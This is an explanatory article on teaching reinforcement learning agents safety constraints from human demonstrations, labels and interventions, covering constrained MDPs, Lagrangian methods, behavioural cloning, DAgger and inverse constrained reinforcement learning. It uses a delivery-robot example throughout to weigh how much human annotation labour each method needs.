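# Teaching reinforcement learning agents safety constraints from human demonstrations and feedback, and whether the human labour scales

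## Safety constraints and the human data used to teach them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, so that the agent receives more reward in later runs. The sequence of situations and actions in one run is called a trajectory.

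A robot delivering parcels along a pavement might earn reward for each delivery and lose a little for every second it takes. If the reward doesn't account for pedestrians, a policy that shoves through a crowd scores better than one that waits. The robot therefore needs a constraint, which is a limit on its behaviour that must hold however much reward breaking it would bring. An engineer can sometimes program the limit directly, but often nobody can write down exactly what it should be, such as what counts as driving too close to a child. People then have to teach it by showing safe behaviour, judging the robot's behaviour or stepping in to stop it. These methods all take human time, and researchers disagree about whether the amount needed stays manageable as agents take on more.

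### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, a set of states and actions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version, which goes back to work by Eitan Altman in the 1990s, adds a cost function c, separate from the reward, and a cost threshold d. For the robot, c could equal 1 on every step in which it touches a person and 0 otherwise. Let J_r(π) be the expected total reward of a run under policy π, and J_c(π) the expected total cost. The problem is then:

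maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

Reward ranks only the policies that meet the inequality, so a policy that delivers twice as many parcels but exceeds d is inadmissible. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed this formulation as the standard for agents that must stay safe while they learn. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) still build their overview of the field on it in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. It is popular partly because it is convenient. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the expected cost has the same structure as the expected reward, so the tools for estimating one also work for the other.

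The inequality limits only the average cost, J_c, so individual runs can exceed d. A robot that makes 99 safe deliveries and then pins someone to a wall for 100 steps on the next has an average cost of 1 per run. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) distinguish three levels of safety. A hard constraint holds at every step, a probabilistic one holds with at least a stated probability, and a soft one is only encouraged. They class the expected-cost constraint as soft. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) likewise note in *Safe Score Matching* that even the optimal policy can satisfy the constraint on average while individual trajectories break the limit. Setting d to zero would solve this in theory, because a non-negative cost that averages zero must be zero with probability 1. But an algorithm that estimates the average from a finite number of runs cannot confirm that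 the true average is zero.

Total cost also doesn't show how violations are spread over time. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, show two trajectories with similar total cost, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most three in a row. The longer run is roughly like a robot leaning on a pedestrian rather than brushing past.

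How strict a constraint must be depends on the harm. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a collision in autonomous driving, and accepts soft ones in simulation or where the system can recover. Preventing an agent from hitting people requires a hard constraint by this standard, but most methods for learning from human data produce soft ones.

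A designer must also decide whether the constraint applies only to the finished policy or to every intermediate policy that the robot runs while it learns. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write the stricter demand as J_c(π_m) ≤ d for every policy π_m from the first to the last. The distinction hardly matters in a simulator, but it matters for a robot learning on a real pavement, where collisions during training do real damage.

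Ray and colleagues measure safety during training by the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs divided by the number of steps. Their experiments allowed 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, so a training run that met this limit on average would have a cost rate of at most 0.025. They also point out that a standard learner that stores no past experience must keep having unsafe events to learn about them. Some methods avoid violations while learning, at least in simulation. In *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), the proposed method had no violations but aborted many runs early, while PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, broke the constraint in 4.6% of episodes.

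### Fixed penalties and Lagrange multipliers

The simplest way to keep the robot from touching people is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every contact. Suppose pushing through a crowd saves time worth 3 units of reward and causes one contact. With a penalty of 2, the robot still gains 1 unit by pushing through, but a penalty of 500 may keep it in its depot, because early in training nearly every outing ends in a contact. Ray and colleagues object that a designer cannot determine the correct penalty from the desired level of safety before running the algorithm. They add that even a fixed penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not address safety during training.

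Finding a good penalty value takes a lot of computation. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example from outside reinforcement learning, where finding an acceptable penalty took seven complete training runs for a neural network in which at least half the parameters had to be zero. They also argue that penalties weaken accountability, because lowering one relaxes the safety requirement but can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising the cost limit d visibly changes the specification. In some problems, no fixed penalty gives the right answer. In constrained reinforcement learning, a suitable value exists in theory, but finding it can be as hard as solving the original problem. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with 25 different fixed values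 on each of eight simulated tasks and found that the best value depended on both the task and the cost limit.

Lagrangian training adjusts the penalty automatically. It replaces the constrained problem with a single expression,

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d),

in which λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the current price of one unit of cost. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It improves the policy at the current price, and then it updates the price:

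λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c(π) − d)),

where η is a small step size. While the cost exceeds d, λ rises; when the cost is below d, λ falls, though never below zero. The table follows the delivery robot through four updates with d = 25. The starting value of 1 and the step size of 0.035 are those of Spoor and colleagues; the costs are invented.

| Update | Contact steps per run, J_c | Excess over d | λ afterwards |
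|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | +20 | 1.700 |
| 2 | 33 | +8 | 1.980 |
| 3 | 22 | −3 | 1.875 |
| 4 | 25 | 0 | 1.875 |

After the second update, a contact reduces the robot's reward by almost twice as much as at the start, so the next policy avoids people more. The penalty stops changing once the cost settles at the threshold. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) plots the same rise and fall for a language model that has to be helpful while keeping a measured harmfulness cost under a limit.

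The first two rows also show the method's weakness, as the robot exceeds the limit while the penalty multiplier catches up. Stooke and colleagues trace this to the update rule, under which the multiplier accumulates past excesses. It therefore reacts late, stays high after the cost has dropped, and can swing back and forth throughout training. They added one term for the current excess and another for how fast the cost is changing, which damped the swings in their experiments. Spoor and colleagues later found that neither the plain rule nor a version of the modified one was consistently better, though they tried only one setting of the modified rule, with the rate-of-change term switched off. On a task of steering to a goal under a cost limit of 25, the plain rule finished at 25.5 and the modified one at 30.8.

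Sources differ on how much tuning the multiplier saves. Ramirez and colleagues met their target in a classification task with step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude. But according to *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation of OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, the results are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and step size. Large values reduce the reward, and small ones allow violations. The difference is probably due to noise, because a reinforcement learner has to estimate its cost from a limited number of runs while its policy keeps changing.

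Constraining the agents also reduced their reward. On the 18 simulated robot environments of the 2019 benchmark, Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms cut the excess over the cost limit to about 2 or 3% of unconstrained PPO's, but collected only 24% and 33% of its reward. With a four-legged robot, they collected almost none.

### Separating "do" from "don't"

In 2019 much research on AI alignment, the problem of making an agent behave as its user intends, aimed to learn an agent's whole objective from human data. Ray and colleagues, however, argued for keeping the reward, which specifies what the agent should do, separate from the constraints, which specify what it must not do. They appealed to engineering practice, where making a system safe means keeping it away from the circumstances that lead to harm. They also noted that safety requirements have a saturation point. Once the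 robot keeps a sufficient distance from people, more distance makes nobody meaningfully safer, and the threshold d expresses this directly.

One objection to safety constraints is that they merely move the specification problem, since somebody still has to write the cost function, and a badly written cost function makes an agent unsafe just as a badly written reward does. One answer is that the techniques for learning a reward from human data can learn a cost function equally well, so constraints can be combined with learning from human data. This is correct, but the cost function then needs human data of its own.

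They also conjectured that the separation would make safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks. A reward for assembling widgets may be of little use for learning to assemble doodads, whereas a cost function for "do not physically strike a human" matters whatever the agent is building. They did not test this conjecture, but later work on cost functions learned from human-style feedback did. Their example is a favourable one. In some tasks in their own benchmark, the agent incurs a cost for pressing the wrong button, and which button is wrong changes with the current goal. Such a constraint is tied to its task, so much less of it can transfer.

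### What each form of human data asks of a person

The benchmark's simulator computes costs at every step without human labour. No such signal is available on a real pavement, so people have to supply the information in one of four forms.

A demonstration is a trajectory produced by an expert, usually a person, who respects the constraint. For example, someone skilfully drives the delivery robot through the crowd by remote control. Demonstrations require skill and equipment. *RLHF-Blender* (2023) notes that they generally need an interface built for the particular environment, and that people may be unable to give them at all in some continuous control tasks. They can also be tiring. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compares two groups of twelve people, one answering preference questions and the other correcting a robot by moving it with their hands. On a standard workload questionnaire,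 average physical demand was 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for the hand corrections, with no evidence that the questions took more mental effort. The comparison does not show how many questions it takes to replace one demonstration.

A safety label marks an action, a segment or a whole trajectory as safe or unsafe. A person can label driving from a recording without being able to drive. The difficulty is consistency. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) observes that judgements of a single item have no reference point, so labellers have to keep their own standard steady. That is easy when the question is whether the robot touched anyone, but much harder when it is whether the robot passed too close.

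A preference comparison supplies the missing reference point because the person sees two trajectories and picks the safer one. It does not supply a threshold, since a labeller who prefers a run with one collision to a run with two may find both acceptable, or neither. Ranking more than two trajectories at once yields more information but, according to the same survey, also takes more effort from the labeller.

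In an intervention, a person blocks or replaces the agent's action while the agent is running. If the person keeps control for several steps, it is called a takeover. Intervention is the only one of the four that can prevent the harm it teaches the agent to avoid, and it requires the most attention. The supervisor has to foresee a collision in time to stop it and keep watching through the long stretches when nothing goes wrong.

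Rare dangers are a problem for all four. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that rewards learned from human feedback convey a constraint poorly when it is seldom relevant or applies only under certain conditions. If a child runs out in front of the robot once in ten thousand deliveries, a labeller may review thousands of recordings without seeing it happen.

### Three kinds of annotation labour

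Annotation labour is the human time spent demonstrating, labelling, comparing or intervening. The total depends less on the time each item takes than on how often the work must be repeated.

Some human labour is needed only once. If 5,000 safety labels at five seconds each are enough to train a cost function, people work for about seven hours, however long the robot then operates. Other labour is needed again whenever the policy or the setting changes. A retrained robot may develop a habit that no labeller has judged, such as reversing out of crowds, and a robot that moves from pavements to hospital corridors meets wheelchairs and drip stands. These are examples of distribution shift, a change in the situations an agent meets compared with those in its human data. If each of 100 rounds of retraining required 500 new labels, the labelling would take about 69 hours, and the total would keep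 growing as long as retraining continued.

Supervision takes the most human labour when a person must check every decision the agent makes. In the 2019 benchmark, the simpler robots trained for 10 million steps and the four-legged robot for 100 million. At one second per step, checking a simpler robot's training would take a person almost 2,800 hours, or about sixteen months of forty-hour weeks.

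A method scales if its annotation labour grows much more slowly than the agent's experience. A method that has a person check every decision therefore does not scale. The first estimates of the hours such checking takes came from experiments in which a person blocked an agent's unsafe actions. A method that needs human labour only once scales easily, provided the work never has to be repeated. Methods between these two extremes are harder to judge, because whether they scale depends on how often the agent or its surroundings change enough to make the old data unreliable, and on whether anyone notices those changes.

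## Copying safe demonstrations

The simplest way to use a demonstration is to copy it. In behavioural cloning, a training algorithm fits a policy to an expert's recorded decisions, much as it would fit an image classifier to labelled photographs. For the delivery robot this takes four steps:

1. A person drives the robot by remote control through ordinary pavement traffic, keeping a safe distance from everyone.
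2. Five times a second, the robot stores its sensor readings (the state) and the steering and speed the person chose (the action). A drive of 200 seconds gives 1,000 such pairs.
3. The algorithm adjusts a neural network until its output for each recorded state is as close as possible to the recorded action. For steering, it might minimise the squared difference between the two angles.
4. The network becomes the policy, and the robot drives alone.

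The method needs neither a reward function nor a cost function, and the robot can't hurt anyone during training because it doesn't act until the last step. The human labour ends with the first step. Whether this labour is enough depends on what happens after the copy makes its first mistake.

### How small errors compound

The demonstrations record only the states a careful driver gets into. If the robot trained on them steers slightly too far towards a shop front, it ends up closer to the wall than the expert ever drove. No recorded pair covers the way back, so its next command is little better than a guess. A bad guess takes it even further from the recorded states, a distribution shift caused by the robot's own actions.

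Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the length of a run. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the average probability that the copy chooses differently from the expert in the states the expert visits. Then

J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_E) + T²ε,

where π_E is the expert's policy. The chance of at least one slip in T steps is at most Tε. Until the first slip the copy stays on the expert's path, and after it the worst outcome is a cost of 1 on every step, or T in total. Multiplying the two gives T²ε.

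With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the copy is right 99.9% of the time. If slips are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The bound allows 1,000² × 0.001 = 1,000 extra unsafe steps, which is every step in the run, so it rules nothing out. A robot that never recovered from its first slip would actually spend about 368 of the 1,000 steps in violation on average. Even with a perfectly safe expert, the bound guarantees the 2019 benchmark's limit of 25 unsafe steps only if ε is at most one slip in 40,000 steps.

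Many real tasks are more forgiving, because a small steering error often does no harm. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, meaning that total error does grow this way in some problems. They also saw the effect in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A person steered the kart, and a simple linear controller learned from about 1,000 pairs per lap. More expert laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and the controller learned little from them about getting back from the edge.

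### DAgger: labels on the learner's own states

The same paper proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the expert's advice in the places the copy actually reaches:

1. Train a first policy by behavioural cloning.
2. Let that policy drive and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and retrain.
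5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that performs best in validation.

With one lap labelled per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell off after fifteen. The controller updated its steering five times a second, so fifteen laps amount to about 50 minutes of labelled driving. That is little human labour, but it covers only one track and one very simple controller.

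DAgger removes one factor of T from the bound in favourable cases:

J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_E) + uTε + a constant.

Here ε is the error on states that the learners themselves reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, and ignoring the constant, a limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 allows one wrong action every 40 steps. The guarantee covers the best policy from all the rounds, and the number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT. The guarantee also requires a strongly convex training loss (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point). The loss for the kart's linear controller meets this condition, but the losses for neural networks generally do not.

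DAgger's guarantee is weakest for the violations that a designer most wants to prevent, because u can be large when an expert cannot recover from a mistake. A kart that falls off the track reappears in the middle of it, so a mistake does little harm. If the delivery robot brushes a lamp post, an expert can steer it away on the next step. If it rolls off the kerb in front of a lorry, no expert can undo the mistake, so u can be as large as T and the bound returns to T²ε.

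DAgger also needs people to provide labels after every round, whereas behavioural cloning needs their demonstrations only once. In a second experiment, on the platform game Super Mario Bros., Ross and colleagues used 5,000 labels per round for 20 rounds. A planning program with full access to the game's internal state supplied the labels. At one second per label, a person would have needed about 28 hours.

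The states that need labels can also be dangerous, because the robot reaches them by running a policy that still makes mistakes. The algorithm can let the expert choose the action on a share of the steps that shrinks each round. This reduces the danger in the early rounds, but the expert has to control the robot as well as label states. In later versions, the expert helps only in selected states.

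### Does a longer run make copying harder?

For over a decade, the T² bound was the standard argument for paying this price. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth comes partly from the way earlier analyses measured error. They trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the expert's action. They then asked how likely the copy is to depart from the expert anywhere in a run, instead of counting errors step by step. With probability at least 1 − δ, the copy's shortfall in expected reward is at most

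8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations, R is the range of the total reward in a run and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. T does not appear. If a run scores 1 when it contains no violation and 0 otherwise, then R = 1, and a long run is no harder to copy than a short one. If every step can cost 1, then R = T and the growth is linear.

The result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, that the candidate policies include the expert's, and that the policy shares its parameters across steps, as a single network does. Then no method that queries the expert online, including DAgger, can improve on the result for every class of policies. Foster and colleagues confirmed the pattern with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, where the copy's shortfall did not increase with the length of the run. In both cases they copied a trained program,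 which is more consistent than a person.

The bound does not depend on T, but a useful guarantee still takes many demonstrations. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, the bound equals about 140/n, so guaranteeing that violations occur in at most 1% of runs takes 14,000 demonstrations. At three minutes each, that is 700 hours of driving. In practice, far fewer demonstrations are usually enough, but a neural network can represent far more than a million policies, which raises the number required for the guarantee.

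The agent needs even more demonstrations when the expert is inconsistent. If the expert sometimes passes a pram on the left and sometimes on the right, the error falls only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. When every step can incur a penalty, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T².

A copy can match an expert exactly when there are only a few possible moves, but a steering angle varies continuously, so the copy will nearly always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such errors can grow exponentially. In the systems it constructs, the error in operation after T steps is at least proportional to 1.05^T times the achievable training error, until it reaches a fixed ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. This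 happens even though the systems are stable, meaning that disturbances die out by themselves, and the expert itself incurs no penalty.

The proof uses two possible worlds that the learner cannot tell apart using the demonstrations. In each world, the expert's small corrections keep the system stable, but the same corrections would destabilise the other world. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not match the demonstrations. Whichever expert the learner imitates, it may be in the other expert's world, where its small errors compound.

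The result applies to every algorithm that learns only from expert data, provided the final policy is smooth, looks only at the current state and adds at most a fixed kind of noise. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states prevent the exponential error growth. In simulations, action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time, and diffusion policies, which build an action by refining random noise, also reduced it. These changes to the policy require no extra human time, although a robot that commits to eight actions in advance cannot change them if a child appears after the second. If the system itself is unstable, no policy trained only on expert trajectories avoids exponential error growth in the worst case.

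The walking robot in the 2024 experiments also had continuous actions, and its errors did not grow with T. Exponential growth therefore shouldn't be expected in every robot, but a designer still has to rule it out for a particular one.

### Why a copy of a safe driver is not a constrained policy

Even a policy that copies the demonstrations accurately contains no constraint. The training loss is the same for a steering error of five degrees towards a child as for one of five degrees away. Safe demonstrations also contain no violations, so they don't show which habits keep people safe and which don't matter. For example, a driver who always stays left of the bollards may be avoiding cyclists or following a preference.

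Safe demonstrations also contain few recoveries. In the Mario experiment, the planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the agent trained to copy it often got stuck right against one. A demonstrator can supply recoveries on purpose. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses the practice of adding noise to some expert runs, which records corrections in the directions where errors compound most easily. Doing this on a real pavement means deliberately nudging a robot off course near people while somebody steers it back.

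Further training can remove whatever caution a cloned policy has. Engineers often clone an expert first and then improve the policy with reinforcement learning. If the second stage uses only the reward, nothing in its objective preserves the distance that the demonstrator kept from pedestrians. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) shows how strong the incentive to abandon caution can be. In a simulated navigation task, a careful person earned a reward of 11.4 per episode with no safety cost, while an agent trained only on reward earned 27.5 with a safety cost of 49. That agent learned from scratch, so the comparison shows how much reward a cloned policy would gain by losing its caution, but not that this happens.

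### Adding a constraint to imitation

If an engineer can write the constraint down, training can enforce it while the agent learns to copy the demonstrations. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, alternate an ordinary imitation step with a block of safety steps. Each safety step pulls the network's actions towards the nearest actions that satisfy the constraint. On a simulated racing task, this cut the share of episodes with a violation from 15% to 1% without slowing the laps. Adding a fixed penalty for violations to the imitation loss left about six times as many violating episodes as the interleaved method, even at the best penalty weight. However, the theoretical guarantee that the constraint is satisfied covers only states in the training data, and an agent that drifts from the demonstrations reaches states outside it. The method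 also doesn't help with limits that nobody can specify.

When the safety limits are unstated, the demonstrations have to act as the constraint. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, train an agent to maximise reward while limiting how far its choices may differ from the expert's in the demonstrated states. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit. This addresses the problem of reward training after cloning, because the demonstrations constrain the agent throughout training.

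The method, SCOPIL, was tested on a game in which the player tilts a board to roll a marble into a hole without crossing certain lines and circles. After learning from 40 demonstrated games, containing 850 recorded decisions, it averaged 0.087 violations per game (0.6% of steps). An agent trained only on reward averaged 1.99 (13% of steps), and a method that first infers the constraint averaged 1.54 (10%). With seven circles and two lines to avoid, and again 40 demonstrations, SCOPIL averaged 1.71 violations per game (2.8% of steps). These tests were fairly easy because games lasted only 20 to 30 steps on average and began from the same positions as the demonstrations, so the agents had little opportunity to drift into unfamiliar states.

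The 2026 method, SafeQIL, addresses those unfamiliar states by using a classifier to estimate whether a state resembles the demonstrated ones. If it does not, the algorithm adds a penalty and discourages the agent from valuing the state more highly than a matched demonstrated state. This makes unfamiliar shortcuts less attractive to the agent. A person used a keyboard to demonstrate each of four simulated tasks 40 times, without any violations. The table gives the average safety cost per episode after training. "Imitation only" is an agent rewarded for behaviour that a classifier cannot distinguish from the person's.

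| Task | Person | SafeQIL | Imitation only | Reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 0 | 34.2 | 44.8 | 49.2 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 0 | 29.3 | 34.0 | 392.2 |
| Press the right buttons | 0 | 70.1 | 98.2 | 299.3 |
| Push a box to a goal | 0 | 57.2 | 88.0 | 245.4 |

SafeQIL was safer than plain imitation on every task, but its average violation score was always above 25, the limit in the 2019 benchmark. On the last two tasks its average reward was negative, so it was safer partly because it failed at the tasks. The results also varied widely between training runs. On the button task, the standard deviation over three runs was 73, larger than the average.

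Another approach adds the violations that safe demonstrations lack. SafeDICE, an earlier method, learns from demonstrations that people have labelled undesirable, so someone has to produce or find bad behaviour as well as good. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) avoids this labour. During imitation, it uses unlabelled observations to learn a barrier, a function that separates safe regions from unsafe ones.

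### More demonstrations, or more varied ones

The obvious response to these costs is to collect more data. Papadopoulos and Vouros tried this with SafeQIL on two of their tasks, and it did not reliably help:

| Demonstrations | Cost, reaching goals | Cost, pushing a box |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 34.2 | 57.2 |
| 80 | 29.5 | 58.1 |
| 160 | 34.1 | 100.1 |
| 320 | 43.9 | 77.3 |

They hypothesize that the demonstrator's strategy drifted over days of recording, so the larger sets contained conflicting answers to nearly the same situation. This fits the theory, in which an inconsistent expert is much harder to copy than a consistent one. But with three training runs per setting, some of the variation may be noise.

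Research on robot manipulation is more encouraging. According to *The Curse of Precision* (2026), the performance of imitation-trained robots with new objects in new places follows a power law in the number of objects and environments in the training data, so each doubling of that number improves performance by the same factor. Adding variety helped far more than adding demonstrations in the same setting. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) likewise found that widening the range of tasks helped more than adding demonstrations of each task. For the delivery robot, an hour of demonstrations in each of ten neighbourhoods should therefore teach more than ten hours in one.

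Even if the failure rate follows a power law in the number of environments, making failures rare can take a lot of human labour, because a person has to go to each new environment and demonstrate. If the failure rate were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of environments, an exponent chosen only for illustration, reducing it from 10% to 1% would take 100 times as many environments, and reaching 0.1% would take 10,000 times as many.

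These trends also describe how well robots carry out tasks, not how safely. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) scores robots in unfamiliar settings on throwing away rubbish, pressing buttons, pouring water and fetching drinks. If a robot is scored only on whether it fills a cup, leaving the cup empty and pouring hot water over somebody's hand both count as failures. *How Well do Diffusion Policies Learn Kinematic Constraint Manifolds?* (2025) is one of the few studies that vary the amount of data and count violations separately. It used up to 200 demonstrations of a pick-and-place task and tested each policy 200 times. Its constraint is a geometric limit on the robot's own configuration, which is much easier to measure than whether the robot came too close to a person.

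## Inferring an unstated constraint from demonstrations

Cloning a policy from demonstrations does not produce a constraint that later reward training must respect. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is meant to recover the unstated constraint from the same kind of demonstrations. It assumes the reward is known, finds where the expert passed up reward, and infers what might have ruled out the higher-reward option. If this works, people demonstrate once, and engineers can impose the recovered constraint on every policy they train afterwards, even for a different task.

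### What a detour implies

Suppose the delivery robot has to get from its depot at S to a customer at G on this grid. It can move up, down, left or right, and each move reduces its reward by 1.

| S | A | B | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q | R | T |

The shortest route, S–A–B–G, takes three moves, but a person driving the robot by remote control takes S–P–Q–R–T–G, which is five. Someone who only wanted to save moves would have taken the shorter route, so A, B or both may be off limits.

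Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a calculation. They assume that the expert chooses at random among the allowed trajectories but favours those with more reward. A trajectory τ with total reward R(τ) then has the probability

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z if τ is allowed, and 0 if it is forbidden,

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all allowed trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the maximum-entropy model. Of all the ways to choose trajectories that earn the same average reward, it is the most random.

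If the robot never revisits a cell, there are eight routes from S to G: the shortcut, six routes with five moves, and one with seven moves. Ruling out a cell removes every route through it and makes the remaining routes more probable.

| Forbidden cells | Routes left | Probability of the person's detour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 7.4% |
| A | 2 | 50% |
| B | 2 | 50% |
| A and B | 1 | 100% |

The detour gives no reason to suspect A more than B, and the detour is most probable if both are off limits. If the person later delivers a parcel to a shop in cell A, that cell must be allowed, leaving only B to explain the earlier detour.

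The conclusion depends on the reward being right. If the person avoided A because its cobbles rattle the parcels, and the reward leaves out rattling, the calculation treats A as forbidden when the person only preferred to avoid it.

### Searching for the constraint

On a 9-by-9 grid there are about 2 × 10^24 possible sets of forbidden cells, too many to compare one by one. Scobee and Sastry therefore add constraints greedily:

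1. Calculate how likely the modelled expert is to enter each cell, given the constraints found so far.
2. Set aside every cell that appears in a demonstration, since all demonstrations must be safe.
3. Forbid the remaining cell that eliminates the most probability.
4. Repeat until another constraint barely improves the match between the predicted and observed trajectories.

The same procedure can forbid actions or features of the surroundings as well as cells. The first two constraints it adds eliminate at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair would. However many it adds, they eliminate at least 63% as much as the best possible set of the same size.

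The stopping rule determines how many cells the search forbids. The search stops when forbidding another cell would lower the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted distribution is from the observed one, by less than a set threshold. In the delivery example, forbidding one cell lowers the divergence by 1.91, and forbidding the other lowers it by a further 0.69. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used for their main results, the search would forbid both cells. With a threshold of 1, it would stop after one, but the choice between A and B would be arbitrary. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an alternative that subtracts a penalty for the size of the constraint set. A penalty of 1 per cell would also leave a tie between A and B.

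Scobee and Sastry tested the search on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It found most of the constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The task was to travel from the bottom left to the bottom right, so an expert would hardly ever make that move. The omission is harmless on this task, but a robot sent to the top left could break the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the search also forbade many things that were allowed.

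In one experiment, sixteen volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The reward function came from earlier recordings of people crossing the same space when it was empty. The search for constraints detected the obstacle, but it marked only some of the obstructed cells and mistakenly marked three free ones.

A list of cells is no use for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a neural network ζ that gives each state and action a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Training alternates between the policy and the constraint:

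1. Train a policy to maximise reward while avoiding what ζ currently forbids, using a Lagrange multiplier.
2. Run this policy in a simulator and record its trajectories.
3. Adjust ζ to increase the average of log ζ(τ) over the expert's trajectories minus its average over the policy's, where ζ(τ) is the product of the scores along a trajectory.
4. Return to step 1 with the new constraint.

On the delivery grid, if the network starts by allowing everything, the first policy takes the shortcut through A and B. The expert never entered either cell, so their scores fall, and the next policy is less likely to enter them. Once the policy's trajectories match the expert's, the two averages cancel and ζ stops changing. An extra term pushes the scores towards 1 so that the network forbids as little as possible.

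Anwar and colleagues reuse one batch of trajectories for up to ten updates of ζ, because training a policy from scratch after every update would be slow. They reweight the trajectories to account for the changed constraint, and stop early if the old and new policies would differ too much.

Anwar and colleagues tested the inverse method on simulated robots with a hidden boundary behind the starting point. The trained agents respected the boundary and earned about as much reward as the expert. A variant of an established imitation method did equally well here, but its constraint did not transfer to other robots. When the constraints learned from a four-legged robot were applied to a copy with two disabled legs, only the agent using the inverse method's constraint reached the expert's level. The rival constraints also prevented every violation, but they forbade so much that the agents earned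 less than one trained without any constraint. They did no better on a simple point robot, for which the learned constraint used only the robot's position.

This result supports the conjecture that constraints transfer between tasks more easily than rewards, at least when the boundary is fixed. However, a constraint on joint angles would not apply to a robot without joints.

### What safe demonstrations cannot reveal

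Forbidding both A and B made the person's detour certain, and the same thing happens in larger problems. Scobee and Sastry note that if any set of states and actions can be a candidate constraint, the best explanation always forbids everything the expert did not do. A delivery robot constrained this way could only repeat recorded drives.

Inferring a constraint from demonstrations is an ill-posed problem because more than one constraint can fit the data, so choosing between them requires further assumptions. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that different combinations of reward and constraint can also explain the same behaviour. The usual remedy is to assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest constraint set that explains the demonstrations. Preferring the smallest set favours leaving things allowed when the evidence is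 weak, which is an uncomfortable default for safety.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, worked out how much can be known without such a preference. Their method generates trajectories that would do better on the task objective than the expert's. If the expert is optimal, each of these must contain at least one unsafe state. To test whether a cell must be unsafe, the method assumes it is safe and searches for a set of unsafe cells that still explains all the data. The cell is proven unsafe only if no such set exists. After the first delivery, neither A nor B can be proven unsafe, but B can be once the robot has visited the shop in A.

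They tried this on a 5-by-5 grid, which has about 33.6 million possible unsafe sets. Four demonstrations reduced these to 256 when the learner used only the cells the expert had visited. Adding the shorter routes that the expert had avoided left three. More demonstrations could not reduce the number further, because no task had a shorter route through just one of the two cells still in doubt. The delivery grid has the same problem if A and B are both off limits, because no safe drive will enter either cell and no other delivery has a shorter route through only one of them.

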